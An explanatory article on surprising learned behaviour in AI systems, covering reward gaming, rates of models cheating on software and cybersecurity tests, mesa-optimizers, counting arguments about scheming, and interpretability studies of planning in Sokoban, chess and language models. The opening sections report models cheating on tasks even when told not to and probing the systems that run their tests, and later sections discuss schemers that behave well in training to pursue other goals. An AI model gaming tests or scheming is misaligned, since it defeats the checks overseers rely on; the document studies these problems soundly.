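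Cheating rates can also change quickly. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. By November, a later model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Sol, had one of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they work on it.

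### Are these just design errors?

In several of the stories that Dharna and colleagues collected, somebody designed a bad reward or left a flaw in a simulator, then fixed it after noticing the problem. One researcher, Whidden, rewarded an agent in Pokémon Red for seeing new screens, hoping that it would explore. The agent stayed in the first town and watched the animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map. A sceptic could say that all unwanted habits and shortcuts are design mistakes of this kind, and so are not special to learned programs.

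DeepMind trained a network to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for something else, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to use the coils that way again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it could still control the plasma.

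The sceptic is right that people made these mistakes and that many were easy to correct. The reactor's designers knew that the coils shouldn't be used that way and could have said so at the start. Reward gaming in particular is good evidence for the first proposed cause of surprises, an incomplete criterion.

But Dharna and colleagues reply that most experienced researchers have learned to expect loopholes in reward functions, and they recommend distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. In one project based on the game StarCraft II, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, so they learned to let the enemies' shields recharge and then damage them again. In experiments without that reward, the agents learned to leave the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won the battle for them.

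The mistake is also harder to identify in the other cases. Betley and colleagues wanted a model that wrote insecure code, and they got one. Their examples contained no instruction about how to answer general questions, so there was no faulty instruction to correct. In CoinRun, the designers could have moved the coin around during training, but only if they had already thought the agent might learn to "go to the right".

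The goblins are the closest to an ordinary bug, because OpenAI found a specific cause and removed it. But that cause was a reward, and no instruction to mention goblins existed anywhere. According to Rogero, the Nerdy reward came from a reward model, so the preference for creatures was probably in the weights of a second network, where nobody could have read it. The investigators found it by comparing thousands of outputs with their scores.

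Removing the cause didn't fix the models that had already learned from it, either. Restoring a missing `=` in an insertion sort fixes it immediately for every list. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to ask the model to avoid the habit, and a written ban is much less reliable than a corrected line of code. In METR's 2025 tests, one model cheated on 80% of attempts, and it still cheated on 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat". When asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended, it cheated on 95%.

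Bans on cheating have had more effect on newer models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a ban increased cheating in four models. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test.

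The ban on goblins is likewise only an instruction in the prompt, and the network's weights haven't changed. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want it to mention goblins again.

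## Should we expect training to produce networks that search internally?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have used only heuristics, such as "jump when an enemy is close" and "otherwise run right". Or it may have worked out where several sequences of moves would lead and picked the one that ended furthest to the right. The second would be internal search, which is computation inside a network that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. Both methods could produce identical behaviour on the training levels. But if a level had a wall too high to jump, the heuristics would keep running the agent into it, while a search might find a way round.

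Samuel wrote the code that made his checkers program look ahead. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks whether training could produce a search that nobody wrote. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the loss or reward that the developers chose. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to score its options, and no developer writes it.

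### Why a search might be worth learning

Some tasks don't need search. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on the game doesn't need to learn anything more elaborate. Chess has far too many positions for a few rules to be enough, and the best chess systems in 2019 combined a trained network with a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without the hand-written search would plausibly have to learn to do something similar itself.

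They illustrate the effect of variety with a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own strategy. Building a search that adds x bits to every decision costs f(x), and training divides the rest among the situations as ready-made heuristics. Each situation then gets

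(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits of training to add one bit of search, which helps in every situation. With 100 situations, using those 1,000 bits on heuristics instead would add ten bits for each situation, so heuristics are better. With 10,000 situations, heuristics would add only a tenth of a bit for each, so search is better.

The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true. "Don't leave the queen undefended" is useful in an enormous number of chess positions, and a network has to learn it only once. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a toy and that N is vague. The model gives a reason for variety to favour search, but not a way to work out how much variety is enough.

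Their other main argument is about compression. Take mazes on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with exactly one route between any two squares. There are 557,568,000 of them. A program could store the way out of each one in a table with 557,568,000 rows, or it could use this:

```
def solve(start, goal, neighbours):
    routes = [[start]]
    seen = {start}
    while routes:
        route = routes.pop(0)
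        if route[-1] == goal:
            return route
        for square in neighbours(route[-1]):
            if square not in seen:
                seen.add(square)
                routes.append(route + [square])
```

The function `neighbours` returns the squares that can be reached in one step in the current maze. The routine extends every partial route one square at a time until one reaches the goal, and it works for mazes of any size.

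Hubinger and colleagues add that training on a single maze might be enough to favour search. The search routine is about 350 characters long, while a list of 1,000 turns takes at least 1,000 characters. A training method strongly biased towards short programs could therefore produce a program that solves every maze after seeing only one. Real training has a simplicity bias, but it is uncertain how closely that bias tracks program length.

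Compression also favours any short, general procedure, whether or not it searches. The modular-addition network replaced its memorised sums with a general method based on circles, which doesn't involve trying out sequences of steps. The argument that compression favours search is strongest for tasks like mazes, where there is no obvious short rule that gives the answer directly.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict people could also lead to search, because people plan, and a network that models planning might reuse that ability for its own decisions. If so, a network is likely to learn to search from text written by people. They also compare training to evolution, which produced both plants that follow fixed responses and humans who can plan for situations their ancestors never met. This shows that an optimisation process can produce another optimiser, but they warn that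 the analogy doesn't hold in detail.

### Looking ahead in a fixed number of layers

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers. The maze routine can repeat its loop as often as a maze requires, but a forward pass has only as many stages as the network has layers. If each layer extended a route by one step, a network with 30 layers could extend it by at most 30 steps per pass.

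Layers can do better than this by working on many routes at once. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained on graphs of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a route between them. The researchers found that a successful network kept a record, for every point at the same time, of the other points reachable from it. If the record for A includes B, four steps away, and the record for B includes C, another four steps on, the next layer can add C to the record for A. The distance covered by each record can therefore double with each layer.

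Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a result of this kind. For any k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. So limited depth doesn't rule out looking a long way ahead. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent still has to find them.

### Half a search routine solves nothing

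Gradient descent can miss a short program if no path of roughly steady improvement leads to it, as happens with parity. Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of reachability, and worry that much of a search routine might have to be in place before it helps at all. The maze solver, for example, would solve no mazes with half its lines deleted.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a centre. The model is given the point at the end of one branch and has to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so it can't rely on a local clue. It can trace the links back from the end, but if the branch is six steps long and the model can trace only three, its guess will be no better than if it had traced none.

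A small transformer trained on branches of a single length, without supervision on the intermediate steps, could learn the task for branches up to three steps long. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, managed five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

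The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, a heuristic that is right one time in five when there are five branches. On branches of four steps or more, it did not get past this heuristic and went on to memorise the training graphs. The larger models trained on five-step branches could handle up to eight steps, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than chance. This shows that part of the difficulty is discovering how to search during training, since the models could carry out longer searches than they could discover.

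The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* could learn to search more easily because their best training set mixed short searches with long ones. Each extra step of look-ahead solved a few more problems, so gradient descent could improve the networks gradually. One network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also complete searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. The researchers had to construct the graphs carefully, because in randomly generated graphs the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a network trained on those did badly on longer searches. Even with good data, searching larger graphs was harder to learn, and adding weights didn't solve the problem.

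Ordinary training data probably include both easy and hard problems, which would help a network build up a search gradually. But nobody has filtered out the problems that a heuristic can solve, so a network could get those right without searching.

Writing the steps down makes search much easier to learn. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the trace from the end of the branch to the centre, they could handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The text acts as a memory, so the layers need to compute only one step at a time. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient training on suitably chosen examples can teach a two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search in writing, which means following one route to a dead end, backing up to the last junction and trying another route. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the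 harder case in which the network isn't given the map and has to discover it by exploring.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that search would become more likely if a network could store intermediate results and spend longer on each decision. Reasoning models now do both, so the argument is stronger for the whole process of reasoning than for a single forward pass. Within a single pass, the evidence so far suggests fairly short look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that planning grew with model size but that even their larger models seldom planned far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also reports limited foresight. People can follow a search written out as text more easily than one inside the layers, provided that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

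### Short programs and fast ones

The maze table is enormous but quick, because it finds the route in one look-up. The search routine is tiny but may have to visit all 25 squares. A preference for short programs therefore favours the search, and a preference for fast ones favours the table. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible circuit of logic gates for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A search does some work on options it rejects, and a circuit with no spare gates presumably can't do that.

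A neural network has too few weights to store half a billion mazes, which favours search, but it also has too few layers to run a long loop, which favours stored heuristics. Training also takes far more computation than producing one answer, so it is often more efficient to do the hard work once, during training, and store the results. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that this was why most networks of the time were probably collections of heuristics. The partial rules that Llama uses for arithmetic fit that description, even though a short general method exists.

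A trained network seems more likely to combine heuristics and search than to rely on only one of them. In the chess systems of 2019, learned heuristics picked out promising moves and the search examined those. A trained network could similarly use heuristics for familiar cases and a short search for the rest. The theoretical argument gives a fair reason to expect some search in models that train on varied problems and can write out their reasoning, but a much weaker reason to expect a long, hidden search in a single forward pass.

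### Bottle caps, missiles and plants

Testing for optimisation would be easier if we could recognise it from the outside. One proposal is that a system optimises something to the extent that there would be less of it without the system. The AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that a bottle cap would then be optimising for water to stay in the bottle, and Filan's liver would be optimising Filan's bank balance, since a person without a liver can't earn money. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds that the test can miss real optimisers. For example, a chess program that chooses every move by search makes no difference to the result if an equally good program would otherwise have taken its place.

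Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to argue that whether a system is optimising depends on what happens inside it. The human designer searched for a good way to keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Looking inside a system doesn't always show whether it is optimising, though. Nielsen's digit recogniser computes a score for each of ten digits and picks the highest, which sounds like evaluating options and selecting one. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers don't in general perform optimisation, but concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser. It may help to ask whether the network computes what each option would lead to, which the digit recogniser doesn't need to do.

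*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one, and output only the best, as gradient descent does with weights. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't try many routes and keep the best, so it has to correct its course as it flies, which it may do with fixed formulas and no search. A chess program is a controller in the game, where it can't take back a move, but it uses selection to choose each move.

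The 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out control. Demski considers this questionable, because a controller can be powerful without searching. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by reacting to each deviation, and a plant achieves much more complicated things with no obvious representation of a target. A network made entirely of heuristics might likewise push the world towards a bad outcome without planning to.

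*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by its outward behaviour. Such a system moves towards a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, repeatedly changing x to lower (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the program brings it back down to 1.41421. Insertion sort, by contrast, cannot recover an item that someone overwrites while it is running, so the wrong item ends up in the list.

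By this standard, a ball rolling into a valley is an optimising system, and so is a growing tree, but a network that identifies faces is not. Flint also asks how easily a system can be retargeted. Changing a few entries in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different room, while no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different valley. Being easy to retarget comes closer to what people usually mean by having a goal than searching does.

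The difference between these definitions matters to a developer because finding no search inside a network would be good evidence that it doesn't compare plans, but wouldn't show that it gives up when something gets in its way.

### Searching, having a goal and having the wrong one

Discussions of mesa-optimizers often treat three claims as one: that a network searches, that it searches towards a goal stored inside it, and that this goal differs from the training objective. Each could be true without the next, and each would surprise developers in a further way.

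A network that searches but has no goal that lasts beyond the conversation would surprise people through its methods. In a chess game, it could look ahead, score moves by whatever the user had asked for, and find a move that no one had seen before and that training had never specifically rewarded. GenProg's search produced its empty list once, during development, and people could inspect the result before using it. A search inside a network would run again every time someone used the model.

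A network with a stored goal would also look for another route if one were blocked, and it would pursue the same goal in very different situations. This would make it more predictable in one respect. Someone playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

But search may not give a network a goal in that sense. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) imagine a hospital system that prompts a language model for many plans for an operation, uses a second network to estimate the chance of a malpractice lawsuit from each, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that if the system considered far more plans, it would find ones that happened to get extremely low scores from the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. In their view, it wouldn't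 start blackmailing the hospital's managers, even though one might say that its goal is to avoid lawsuits.

That is a good argument against assuming that search leads to cunning plans, but a hospital that never operates would still be an unpleasant surprise, and an example of the finished system gaming its reward. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent goal, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

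Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would keep a goal separate from the skills that serve it. A network that could pursue any goal placed in a "goal slot" would have to retain knowledge useless for its current goal, and specialising is more efficient. In the discussion of their essay, one critic replied that some people seem to have goals of this sort, or at least something in the brain that one could change to redirect them. Anyone who argues that AI systems won't have such goals needs to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans.

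If the network learns a different goal from the one its developers intended, they are surprised by what it uses its skill to do. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for red objects instead, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. An agent can make this mistake without searching, but search would make it more serious, because the agent could find ways to reach red objects that no heuristic from training would have produced.

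### Counting the possible goals

Many different stored goals could lead a network to behave well in training, and the developers intended only a few of them. Some people conclude that training will probably produce one of the others. In a report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a version of this counting argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that is honestly trying to do the task needs a fairly specific goal, so there are in some sense more possible schemers.

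Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers on other problems. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise, as do networks that learn simple Boolean functions from half a truth table. Counting functions doesn't show which ones training will produce, because training doesn't pick them at random.

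In the same discussion, Hubinger answered that one should count programs instead of functions. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and bits after its working part have no effect. A rule that needs 5 bits appears in 2^15 = 32,768 strings, while a rule that needs 15 appears in only 32. Like Solomonoff induction, this count gives more weight to short programs, so it favours learning a pattern over memorising examples. Belrose doubted that reasoning about such programs carries over to neural networks at all.

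Hubinger's way of counting is probably better, but because it gives shorter programs more weight, the answer depends on whether the unwanted goals are simpler than the intended one, and counting the unwanted goals is no longer enough. Speed matters too, because a scheming system has to keep track of both its real aim and the behaviour that hides it. One participant argued that larger networks have room for slower programs, so speed should limit them less and simplicity should matter more.

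The remedy for CoinRun offers a little evidence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the coin had to move in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. The agent learned to go for the coin, even though a vast number of strange rules would have fitted those levels equally well. But CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so the result is only weak evidence about systems that could scheme.

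*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks two points on the edge and joins them, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint from anywhere in the circle. Counting goals has the same problem, since the result depends on what one treats as equally likely.

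A critic objected that, under almost any reasonable way of counting, only a tiny share of possible goals are good for people. A reply in defence of the essay was that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs. A small share of the possibilities can still be the usual result if the selection process favours it, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to design training that favours the goals people want.

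## What has been found inside networks that seem to plan?

For some trained networks, researchers can find out whether the network searches, which counting possible goals can't show. They record the numbers that flow between layers, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. Most of this work has used puzzle games, chess and rhyming verse, where it is fairly clear what a plan would look like.

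### Routes drawn on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and ruins the level. Players who start pushing before working out the routes often get stuck.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning over two billion moves. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. Nobody gave it a planning routine or the rules of the game. It receives a picture of the board and outputs a move. Its three layers run three times before each move and keep some of their results for the next move.

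Earlier researchers suspected that this kind of network planned. It solved 4.7% more levels when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move, and it often paused for a few steps before doing anything useful.

Each layer stores its results in 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many record which way the agent will push a box. A high number in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, two squares have high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels hold moves that are more than ten steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the second box's direction until the first box has gone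 through.

The researchers counted 59 of these path channels. The other 37 channels mostly record the next move or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning. To test whether the network relied on its stored routes, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

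They then edited the channels in 10,000 game situations, trying to make the agent switch to a move they had picked. The table compares their success with that of earlier probes, which are small formulas trained to read information out of a network's activity.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
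| Path channels for boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes only | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent only | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The channels for the agent's own path score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was.

### How the routes grow and disappear

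The network builds its routes from both ends. Some weights mark the squares next to each box and each target. Others extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels, which stop a route from extending through the obstacles. The weights that extended the route can also carry the negative numbers back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can form. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another at the square where the routes part, and the strongest channel determines which route is kept.

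Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing on a level where the obvious route runs into a wall. When they changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test at moments, taken from 512 levels, when the network had just dropped part of a route. The change kept the route in place 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

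This seems to meet the definition of internal search, because the network starts several routes, abandons the ones that fail and chooses among the rest. It also has a partial model of the rules, since the weights that extend a route encode where a push would move a box.

However, the network compares routes crudely. The researchers planted two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. So it picks whichever route connects first. The first to connect is usually the shortest, because routes grow one square at a time, but the reward penalized every move and the network's comparison doesn't count moves.

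On this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist, and that this one has a learned measure of value that differs harmlessly from its reward. The evidence that the network stores a plan is very good. Whether it also stores a goal depends on what counts as a stored goal. The targets' positions come from the picture, and the tendency to move boxes there is spread over the weights that start and extend routes. Nobody has found a separate part that could be changed to make the same planner pursue something else.

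### Four more networks and a bigger board

Networks trained from different random seeds seem to learn a similar design. The researchers trained four more, and an automatic method found both short-range and long-range path channels in all of them. The weights that extend routes looked similar too, and most of the networks had the same competition between directions. In the original network, this competition appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

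This network learned to plan early in training, even though small transformers have trouble learning to look more than a few steps ahead on star-shaped graphs. Its architecture probably helped. Its channels have the same layout as the board, and its weights connect neighbouring squares, so a simple mechanism can extend a route by one square. Planning slightly longer routes also helps on slightly harder levels, so gradient descent can improve the network gradually. A network with a different architecture might learn something else.

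Understanding the mechanism helped the researchers fix a failure. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards and could solve a 20-by-20 level that required backtracking, but it failed on a 40-by-40 version because the numbers in its path channels faded as the routes got longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve the larger level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at that setting.

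Some of the network's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change the route it takes, for no apparent reason.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, normally combines a trained network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers and plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Unlike the Sokoban network, it learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training directly rewarded predicting what a search would choose.

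The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version couldn't, to make it less likely that simple heuristics would be enough to solve them. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook won't go there until White's next turn.

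Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They changed a small detail of the position, such as the placement of one piece, and ran the network on the altered board. Then they ran it on the original board, replacing the activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the altered run. In layer 10, replacing the activity for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the activity for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

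In the chess network, an attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections, was enough to lower a 50% probability of choosing the correct move to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and seem to help work out what that piece, such as a rook, could do from its future square. A probe could read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

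Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, which they didn't test for. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, though these were weak. The head in layer 12 helped with the later moves too.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disturbing the square for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compared the two. But the heads respond to particular patterns, such as when the opponent captures a piece on the square it has just moved to, and Cruz can't say whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The case for search is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers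 could follow the routes as they grew. Neither chess study shows a stored goal. A network can judge a move by its consequences without having an aim that lasts beyond the current position.

### Checkmates that Leela found and then dropped

A network can look ahead and still not use the answer it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the chess network Leela would have chosen if its processing had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. It solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same difficulty filter. Of the puzzles where it dropped the correct move, 45.6% ended in checkmate.

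Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working, which suggests that the intermediate layer had not found the correct move by luck. The third move's destination still had an unusually large influence, and the same attention head still passed information back from that square. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

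The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. The researchers used formulas from an older chess program to measure how much each layer favoured moves that protected Leela's king or threatened the opponent. Earlier layers tended to favour threats, while later layers tended to favour protecting the king.

To test whether this caution was the cause, the researchers adjusted the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before but failed 129 it had solved, so the caution sometimes helps. How the network implements this caution is still unknown, and the researchers ran these causal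 tests on only one version of Leela.

Leela's training objective would have favoured the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles, so it doesn't explain the mistakes. The network learns to match the choices of the hand-written search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. These positions probably never came up in training, because the training positions came from Leela's own games, where playing safe is usually sensible. As in CoinRun, the scoring was correct, but the network applied a habit learned in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones.

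Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would have wrongly predicted that it would play the checkmate. A tester who saw only the final moves might conclude that the network couldn't solve these puzzles, even though the solution was present a layer or two earlier. For anyone worried about mesa-optimizers, this means that finding a search inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do, and that a wrong answer isn't good evidence that the network lacks an ability.

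### Does a language model know how the line will end?

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle start the second line of a rhyming couplet without representing the word that will end it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's internal activity represented the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

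This example contains two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it, as "like a starving" leads up to "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence from Claude consisted of a few examples from a model that outsiders can't examine.

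Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds in openly available Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Their simplest task asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-weight model reliably chose "an" when it was needed, doing so in more than 80% of cases. The two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test, the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

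Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found activity that represented "accountant" and made the model more likely to choose "an". Suppressing this activity made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying it by five in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made them much better at it, so these smaller models seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. The mechanism involves both forward and backward planning, but the plan covers only two words.

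The same models did less planning in couplets. When the researchers strengthened a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time without interference. The words in between also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. Occasionally the 14-billion-parameter model represented a word slightly early, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

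Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They changed the activity at a single token near the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme. With this change, one model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines of couplets that each model had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and had the same model fill in the ending. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and the researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights.

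The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a changed plan produced words that suited the new rhyme better. The other study's test, restoring an old rhyme more often than chance, is easier to pass, and the subject of the poem may explain some of the success. After a first line about the night, the second is likely to mention light whether or not the model has planned a rhyme. The evidence for forward planning is therefore stronger than the evidence that models regularly build a whole line around its ending.

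### Where is the rhyme stored?

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) examines which part of the text a model relies on when it chooses a rhyme. The model could rely on the last word of the first line, or on the line break after it, where it might prepare the rhyme before writing the second line. Ma and Rui tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights.

Probes could predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break, especially in larger models. This shows that the information is there, but a model may never use it. So Ma and Rui gave each model a first line ending in a word such as "fright", and replaced the activity at one token with activity from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer of the largest model in each family.

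| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored at the line break. Around layer 30, a few of its attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word of the line to the line break. Five of these heads were enough to produce about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. The other models, including the smaller Gemma models, continued to rely on the last word even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

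A model can go back to the last word of the first line without planning. If it used "fright" only when choosing the final word of its second line, replacing "fright" with "fear" would still affect it. Showing planning requires finding effects on the words before the rhyme, which is why the dispute about backward planning matters. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so their percentages are rough.

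These studies are evidence of planning but not of search, because none shows a language model comparing several possible lines and choosing the best. The only goal they reveal is a word or sound that the prompt calls for, and the model needs to keep that goal only until the line ends. Hanna and Ameisen also found that their models used different mechanisms for different tasks, with no sign of a general planner.

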